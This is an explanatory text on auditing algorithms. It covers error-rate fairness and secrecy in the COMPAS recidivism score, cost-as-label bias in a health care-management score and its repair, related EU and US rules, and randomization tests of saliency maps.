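FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same predictive value, 0.6, and the same false negative rate, 0.4, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The last two factors multiply to (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4 for both groups. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate is 0.40. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, the first factor is 0.4 / 0.6, so the false positive rate is about 0.27. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

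| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correct warnings (60% of them) | 300 | 240 |
| All warnings, if 60% are correct | 500 | 400 |
| False alarms | 200 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Nobody programmed this gap in false positive rates into the score, and it would appear with any formula. The difference in base rates also explains much of the gap in Broward County. If we combine the white defendants' predictive value and false negative rate with the Black defendants' base rate, the identity gives a false positive rate of 38%. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

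A developer could equalize the error rates instead, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4, with the same two base rates, the predictive values would be about 0.67 and 0.57, so the same warning would mean a higher risk in one group than in the other. More accurate prediction reduces this conflict. If both groups had a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, which is far more accurate than COMPAS, the false positive rates in the worked example would be 0.10 and about 0.07.

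ProPublica's test was precise, and anyone with the data could repeat it, but it could not establish which of these quantities ought to be equal. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which the predictive value estimates. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone like him gets a high score anyway. More data from Broward County would make both figures more exact but would not show which should take priority.

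The harm from each kind of error depends on how the county uses the score. If it detains people with high scores, a false positive may keep someone locked up for months, which is a strong reason to care about how those mistakes are distributed. If it uses the scores to offer places on a job programme, a false positive does the person little harm, while a false negative may deprive someone of help. Northpointe built COMPAS for treatment and supervision, and some of the disagreement arose because courts used it more harshly.

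The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the difference between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that effect. ProPublica quotes researchers who had earlier studied another risk score and raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" reoffending. Error rates and predictive values can't reveal this distortion, because both are calculated as if the arrest record were correct.

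So people could share the objection and still want different repairs. Someone who wants equal false positive rates could ask for separate cut-offs, which would mean treating people with the same score differently according to race. Someone who thinks the mistakes are too harmful for everyone could ask the county to raise the cut-off or stop detaining people on the basis of a score. An audit can lead to a repair with a measured effect, as a later audit of a health programme did, but only if the people involved agree on what the repair should equalize.

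### Does the score depend on race?

ProPublica also asked whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who received a medium or high score from race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Under this model, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend had about an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he was white and 26% if he was Black. This comparison is the source of ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

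Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, disputed what this shows about COMPAS. Northpointe's guide for practitioners lists the inputs to the two scores as age, age at first arrest, and subscales covering criminal history, education and work, and drug use. Race is not among them, but a regression can still assign weight to race if race is correlated with an input that the regression measures badly. Rudin and colleagues thought this input was age.

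The guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum, which implies that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this without the formula by looking at the lowest score at each age. That score should belong to someone with no criminal history before the current arrest, so almost nothing except age contributes to it. If the printed formula were right, these lowest scores would fall on a straight line, but they fell on a curve. For the general score, each year lowered the result by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after that.

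The printed formula made a testable prediction, which proved false. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's reply that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. This reply comes close to conceding the point about age. It also means that anyone who relied on the company's own equation, such as a lawyer or reporter, would have been wrong.

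The criticism of ProPublica's regression is weaker. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica used a linear term for age, but the published regression has three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A better criticism is that the bands are too wide. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the general score falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, but ProPublica's model estimates a single age effect for everyone in that range. If the Black defendants in a band were younger on average, some of the effect of age would be wrongly counted as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues report that race and age are correlated in these data, so this could well have happened, but finding out how much of the 45% it explains would take a new regression.

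They then tested directly whether COMPAS scores depend on race. They subtracted the age curve from each defendant's score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the typical error ranged from 0.520 to 0.572 points without race and from 0.506 to 0.562 with it. Because race improved the predictions so little, they hypothesized that COMPAS depends on it at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

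The evidence supports little more than "at most weakly." Adding race reduced the error by a small amount for all four kinds of model and for both scores. The analysis also had no baseline for how far the error would fall if COMPAS did rely on something closely associated with race, such as a defendant's job prospects. The questionnaire includes an item on how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage compared with other people. This kind of reliance couldn't be examined directly because the public data contained none of the 12 items on education and work and none of the 10 on drug use.

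Rudin and colleagues also made a mistake because they didn't have the formula. At first they found that the scores had surprisingly little to do with criminal history. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a clearer relationship.

Only someone who has the completed questionnaires and can run the software can test whether the questions about work and education act as stand-ins for race. That person could replace one group's answers to those questions with answers typical of the other group, keep everything else the same and record how much the scores change. If the scores barely changed, the objection would fail. A large change would identify the questions that Northpointe should remove or reweight. This is the same kind of intervention as the postcode swap in the loan example, and a county that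 already has the software could do it without knowing the formula.

### A simple rule that predicts as well

A secret formula might be worth tolerating if it predicted better than anything public. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested this on the Broward County data. They recruited 400 people online, gave each short descriptions of 50 defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also built a linear model with only two inputs, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

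In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict reoffending. Most of the questions concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction supports the company, finding that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items besides age. But the correction does not help COMPAS much, because 26 inputs are still hard to justify when they predict no better than two.

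The company also complained that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample, which is a better objection. They had fitted the two-input model to records from Broward County, where they also tested it, whereas Northpointe had not built COMPAS specifically for that county. This gave the simple model an advantage. Trying it on defendants from another state would be a stricter test.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with volunteers and then changed the conditions. Under the original conditions, the results were nearly the same. Accuracy was 64% for the volunteers, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression that used the same five facts as the volunteers. But Dressel and Farid had told people after each answer whether they were right, and about half of the defendants had reoffended. Judges rarely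 get such feedback, and many of the outcomes they have to predict are less common.

When Lin and colleagues asked volunteers to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, the volunteers' accuracy fell to 60% without feedback, while COMPAS scored 89%. Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time. A fairer comparison comes from their data on another risk tool, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of people returned to prison. When volunteers with detailed descriptions picked out the riskier half of the group, that half contained 58% of the people who returned, compared with 74% for the LSI-R's pick and 80% for a new statistical model's.

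The replication therefore undermines the claim that untrained people predict as well as software, but not the claim about simple models. Lin and colleagues' five-fact regression did slightly better than COMPAS on general reoffending and equally well on violent crime. In her concurrence to Bradley's opinion, Abrahamson had cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If COMPAS clearly outperformed such models on new defendants, that would refute the objection. Testing this requires only scores, basic records and outcomes.

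A short published rule could replace COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues give an example that a program found in the data: predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Although they do not recommend using it, anyone can read and dispute it. A published rule would end the secrecy that Loomis complained about, but it would not equalize the error rates. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, so someone who objects to unequal false positives has no reason to accept a model just because it is simpler.

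### Wrong answers on the form

Even an accurate formula gives a bad score if someone enters the wrong facts. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the authorities had denied him parole. He failed to get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. The list of questions and answers in *Loomis* could have shown him only which answer was wrong, which he already knew.

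It is unclear how often COMPAS scores are based on wrong inputs. Rudin and colleagues found people in Broward County with long criminal records and very low scores, including a man with the lowest possible score whose record included cocaine trafficking and the aggravated battery of a pregnant woman. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the facts incorrectly or left them out, because only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. But the evidence relies on matching scores to public criminal records, and ProPublica had estimated that nearly 4% of its matches were wrong, so some of these people may have had correct scores but been matched to someone else's record.

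Rudin and colleagues also suggest that with more than 100 questions, an error rate of 1% could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form, which is too pessimistic. If each of 137 answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of forms will contain at least one mistake and about 40% will contain two or more. If only 26 of the answers affect a given risk score, about 23% of forms will contain a mistake that could change it. That is still a lot of people, and most of them could not find out whether their score was affected.

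Publishing the formula would make it easy to check whether a known mistake changed the score, but it would not prevent typing errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone using a simple, public scoring system entered far too short a criminal history, and the defendant murdered a bystander after his release. In Rodríguez's case, the authorities could have checked the effect of the mistake without publishing the formula. They could have entered the correct answer, run the software again and told him the new score. An unchanged score would have refuted his complaint, and a lower one would have given him grounds for a new hearing.

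Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. If so, the agency could have answered Rodríguez's question without revealing a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues point out that the person being scored doesn't have this access. But they also reported in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

### What a person can demand in the European Union

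A European court has since ruled on a question much like Rodríguez's, in a dispute about credit. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the company claimed that a trade secret limited what it had to disclose.

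In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

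Under *Loomis*, Northpointe could keep the formula from both the defendant and the judge, provided that the judge received a warning. The European ruling does not let a company keep it from the judge, and the person affected gets an explanation she can use, though it may reveal less than the full formula. Rodríguez needed an explanation of this kind, telling him what his score would have been if the official had filled in the form correctly. An expert with access to the model can check the explanation by changing the input and running the model again, so the company cannot satisfy the court with one that only sounds reasonable.

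The ruling would not have helped Loomis directly even if he had lived in Austria. A separate EU directive covers the use of personal data in criminal justice, and the right to this explanation applies to automated decisions, whereas a judge sentenced Loomis after considering other evidence as well. What counts as an automated decision is not always clear, since the same court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as one if a lender relies heavily on it. The right also only lets people ask about their own data. Thousands of defendants could each have received a correct explanation of their scores without anyone discovering that the false positive rate was 45% for one group and 23% for another.

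## A health programme that used cost as a measure of need

Auditors of COMPAS had its scores and some court records, but not the formula or most of the questionnaire answers. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had much better access to a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They could see the scores, the inputs, the patients' later outcomes, and the quantity the manufacturer had trained the model to predict. This access let them turn a general concern that algorithms may reproduce racial disparities into a measurable gap with an identifiable cause.

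The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs and use software to predict who they will be. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper examined a tool made by Optum, a large health services company, but does not name the manufacturer.

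### Equal scores, unequal health

The model takes in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It gives each patient a risk score for the following year. At the academic hospital where the researchers worked, the programme automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

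The sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured, with scores from 2013 to 2015. If the score measures need equally well in both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should be about equally sick. Writing H for a patient's health and R for the score, the claim is

E[H | R, white] = E[H | R, Black]

where E[H | R, white] is the average health of white patients whose score is R. This resembles the standard by which Northpointe defended COMPAS, that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. The charge of bias would have failed if the two averages had matched at every score.

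Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

An audit that compared only average scores or enrolment would have missed this. The average Black patient scored slightly higher than the average white patient, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. Black patients also made up 19.2% of the people enrolled in the programme but only 11.9% of the sample. These differences don't show that the programme favoured Black patients, because they were also sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average compared with 1.2 for white patients. Scientific American's *Racial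 Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores, which is true only when one compares equally sick people.

To estimate how many places were at stake, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

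The paper's summary gives 46.5% as the result of remedying the disparity, but no real model is likely to achieve it. The swap relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict. When the researchers later trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group. That figure is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by replacing the score, although the 46.5% does show how badly the score ranked patients at the margin.

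### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The researchers next repeated the comparison with costs in place of health, and the gap nearly disappeared. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model therefore predicted spending about equally well for both groups.

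Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that correctly predicts lower spending for a group will give its members lower scores than equally sick people in the other group.

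Cost was therefore a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the developer trained the model to predict instead of the one its users cared about. A model can predict cost perfectly and still rank patients' need wrongly. Suppose a health system spends $3,000 a year on each chronic condition when the patient has good access to care and $2,000 when access is poor, and the model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

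| Patient | Access to care | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Rank by cost | Rank by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 6 | $18,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Good | 4 | $12,000 | 2 | 3 |
| C | Poor | 5 | $10,000 | 3 | 2 |
| D | Poor | 3 | $6,000 | 4 | 4 |

If the programme has two places, A and B get them, although C is sicker than B. More data or a better training method could not correct this. Comparing the health of patients with equal scores would reveal the fault, since a patient with a score of $12,000 has four conditions if access is good and six if it is poor. Comparing their costs would not, because every patient with that score costs $12,000. The model can produce this result without data on anyone's race or access to care, because last year's costs already reflect both.

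Obermeyer and colleagues give several reasons why hospitals and insurers might spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, even when they have insurance. Black patients may have less trust in doctors, and some doctors may treat them differently. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital's data cannot show how much each cause contributes, but the manufacturer could repair the score without knowing this.

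### Training on a different label

If the label is the problem, changing only the label should change who the model selects. The researchers tested this by training three new models in the same way and on the same patients, without race as an input. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They checked each model on the third of patients they had kept out of training. The table shows what the top 3% of scores captured.

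| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding the patients who would cost most overall, but captured about as much avoidable cost. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that wanted to reduce spending would have had little reason to prefer the original label.

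After finishing this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. The company repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result, whereas Northpointe had disputed ProPublica's conclusion. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions. These published totals give a reduction of 84%, although Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, reports 86%.

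This is good evidence that the label caused most of the measured gap, because the inputs and training stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the new score measures need well. The index included a prediction of chronic conditions, and the test counted chronic conditions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A stricter test would have compared blood pressure or blood sugar at equal scores under the new model, as the researchers had done for the old one. The 84% also comes from comparing predictions on existing records, and nobody had yet enrolled patients using the new score and measured whether they became healthier.

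Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they had a chance to correct bad scores. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling random patients at the same rate within each band of scores. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, compared with 19.2% of the patients actually enrolled. They conclude that doctors redress a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

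### Why nobody had to read the model

These tests, like the postcode test on the loan model, didn't require anyone to understand how the model combined its inputs. The researchers needed the scores and a separate measure of health to find the gap. They also needed cost data, and to know what the model was trained to predict, to explain it. They needed training data to try a repair.

Reading the model might not have helped. Doctors could recognize the asthma term in the pneumonia model as dangerous because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a readable model of healthcare costs might contain only sensible terms, such as one that raises the prediction for a patient who spent a week in hospital last year. The model could still rank patients wrongly by need even if every term were correct. An expert also couldn't fix it by editing a single term, because training on cost affects all of them.

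Secrecy was a more serious obstacle. An outsider with scores and health records could have found that patients with the same score were not equally sick, but would have had to guess why. The guess might have been right, since the scores closely matched costs, but it would have been harder to defend if the company disputed what it had trained the model to do.

Outcome data were essential, and insurance claims alone would have been a poor source. A patient who cannot get to a doctor generates fewer claims, so using claims to measure both need and cost would risk repeating the manufacturer's mistake. The hospital's electronic records added diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Even diagnoses are imperfect, because a doctor has to see a patient to record one. If poor access leads to missed diagnoses, the true gap in illness may be larger than 26.3%. Blood tests help because they show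 how severe a known disease is, but only for patients who have had the test.

The programme could also have distorted the outcomes, much as intensive care had distorted the pneumonia records. If it made enrolled patients healthier, their later health would no longer show how much they had needed it. The researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of this kind. But *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that, in the synthetic data the researchers had released to protect patients' privacy, cost misclassified need, as judged by chronic conditions, at substantially different rates for people in the programme and people outside it. A single estimate of how often cost misclassifies need could therefore be wrong for both groups.

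### Other repairs and remaining doubts

A hospital that has only cost data cannot train on a better label, but it may still be able to improve the score. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reused the released data to train simple and complex models to predict future costs, then judged them by whether they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. It concluded that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some inputs can make a score fairer and more accurate about need.

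The invented patients show how this could happen. If the model used the number of conditions each patient had, but no data on access or past costs, it would predict the same cost per condition for everyone. It would rank the patients A, C, B, D, which is the correct order of need, but its cost predictions would be less accurate. A developer who judged the model by those predictions would reject the improvement.

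Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias outside the company's product, in models they trained on a nationally representative survey to predict who would have high medical expenses. Standard fairness adjustments reduced the health gap among the patients with the highest predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues prefer to change the label, and their case is strong where health records exist, because changing the label addresses the cause of the gap.

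Choosing chronic conditions as the label leaves open what the programme should aim for. A count gives the same weight to mild and severe illnesses, and the sickest patients may not be the ones a nurse would help most. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses a wider form of this problem, in which the available label leaves out some of what decision-makers care about. Finding out who benefits would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

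Later researchers have tried to make the check routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method that uses a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to detect a biased label and choose a fairer one. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models that hospitals already use.

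### Vendors and US health rules up to 2026

In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer planned to include their improvements in a future version of the product. The plan and the 84% reduction show that the company could change the score, but not that any hospital received the new version or that other vendors stopped using cost as their label. Hospitals could find out by asking each vendor what its model predicts and comparing the health of patients with equal scores.

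Federal rules now place some responsibility on the organizations that use such tools. According to DLA Piper's *Non-Discrimination in Healthcare Final Rule imposes diligence obligations on Medicare providers* (2024), the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule in April 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The North Carolina Medical Society says organizations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare reports that these include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, a description that fits the care management score well. However, the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many other health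 tools fall outside the definition.

The duty is general and does not prescribe a test such as comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. A hospital that checked only whether its score predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found nothing wrong with this model.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination. A change in July 2026 may matter more. HHS (2026) announced an end to disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy affects one group disproportionately, even unintentionally. LeadingAge reports that the change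 took effect immediately and without public consultation.

The cost-based score left out race, and its manufacturer seems to have chosen the label for convenience, so a complaint would naturally have alleged disparate impact. Private individuals could not bring such a case under Title VI even before the Justice Department eliminated this kind of liability. National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had left enforcement to federal agencies. Section 1557 has its own regulations, and it is unclear whether HHS will still use them against a hospital whose score produces an unintended racial gap.

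## Saliency maps that barely change when the model is randomized

A developer can respond to an objection about a model's opacity with a post-hoc explanation. For a network that classifies images, this is often a saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird's head, people tend to accept that the network recognized the bird by its head. Some may still doubt that the map shows what the network used, even though it looks right, but that doubt is hard to act on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned it into two tests that a map can fail.

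### How a gradient becomes a picture

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible label. The gradient of a score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes the gradients for all the pixels at once by working backwards from the score to the image. The simplest saliency map shows each pixel's gradient as a shade or colour.

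A model that scores two-pixel images with f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) for every image. If training has set the weights to 2 and −3, an image with a bright pixel, x₁ = 0.9, and a black one, x₂ = 0, has a score of 1.8 and a gradient map of (2, −3). The score is more sensitive to the black pixel than to the bright one, even though the black pixel adds nothing to it.

People who want to see contributions instead can multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives (1.8, 0). Integrated gradients is a more elaborate version of this. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

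IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xⱼ dα

The gradient of a linear model is the same all along the path, so with a black baseline the result is again (1.8, 0). These numbers add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for a linear model, which must be a slip, because the contributions would then add up to only half the difference.)

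Other methods change the backward pass. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero each time it goes back through a ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels and produces a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM heat map by the guided backpropagation map.

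### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the vague doubt with the specific claim that a map explaining what a trained network learned should change when someone destroys what the network learned. The claim that a given method explains the network can then be refuted by showing that its maps stay the same. They compared the trained network with one of the same design but with random weights. Vilas and colleagues later recommended this baseline, and other researchers have since used it to test features found inside language models.

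In the first test, the researchers randomized the weights of the whole network at once, of one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and of successive layers in a cascade from the output down towards the image. They randomized Inception v3, a network trained on photographs from ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing. At each stage they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map.

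The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trains a new network on the result. The researchers trained these networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. A network can reach that accuracy on shuffled labels only by memorizing them, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared their saliency maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans: if someone assigned the diagnoses at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations never revealed anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

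To measure similarity, they used four numbers:

- the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, calculated with the signs of the values
- the same correlation calculated after removing the signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches
- a correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

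They also compared gradient maps with random noise, as a baseline for unrelated maps. On 50 ImageNet images, the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

### Which maps changed

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
| GradCAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
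| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | The map looks similar, but the signs change | The signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still looks important |

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM both failed the randomization test. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made one map with the trained network and another after replacing every weight with a random number. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

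The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no training data and no model, so its output cannot explain a model. Yet it outlines the bird, and someone who already believes the network recognized the bird may take the outline as confirmation.

Adebayo and colleagues showed how a network's saliency map can show edges even if the network has learned nothing. Their example is a single layer that slides a small filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby ReLUs that are on. In an even patch of sky, the nearby ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some are on and some are off, so the sum is different and the edge stands out in the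 map, even if the filter weights are random. The researchers suggested, but did not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

The mixed result for integrated gradients has a simpler cause. Suppose randomization changes the two-pixel model's weights from (2, −3) to (−1, 4).

| Map | Trained weights (2, −3) | Random weights (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3) | (−1, 4) |
| Gradient × input | (1.8, 0) | (−0.9, 0) |
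| Gradient × input, without signs and scaled to a maximum of 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's value, so a black pixel gets a zero whatever the model's weights are. A map that leaves out the signs will therefore show the bright parts of the image for any network. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird remained visible in the map, so people who looked only at the map would have missed the change.

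### A map can pass and still mislead

A map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them. A method could compute the gradient of the two-pixel model and then swap the two numbers. For the trained model it would give (−3, 2), which assigns each pixel the other's importance. For the random model it would give (4, −1). The swapped map changes exactly as much as the correct one, so the method passes the randomization test with the same score.

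The test is severe only for the claim that the map depends on what the network learned. An edge detector would almost certainly fail it, so a method that passes probably does something an edge detector does not. A faithful map must also mark the right pixels, and a method that marks the wrong ones could easily pass. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as checks to run before using a method, and described the paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

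### When the correct map should not change

Failing the test can also be interpreted in more than one way. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A network trained to read digits should use the digit, and a random network also responds mostly to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. If a method highlights the digit for both networks, it may be right both times. ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because many show a single object in the centre.

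To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to label the pair by the espresso. On these tasks they knew in advance what a correct map should highlight.

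In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps, like those from the plain gradient, differed visibly from the maps for a random network. This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The researchers judged these example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but the correct answer was known here, which made a mistake much less likely. They tested randomized weights but not shuffled labels.

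*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 paper, also concludes that a failure shows a problem with a particular combination of method, network and task, and does not establish that the method ignores the weights in general. That correction is fair, but it doesn't help the radiologist much, because she needs to know whether the map is informative about bone X-rays. A method that distinguishes an espresso from a baboon may still produce the same X-ray map for a trained network and a random one, in which case the maps cannot help her find out what the trained network learned, even if both are correct.

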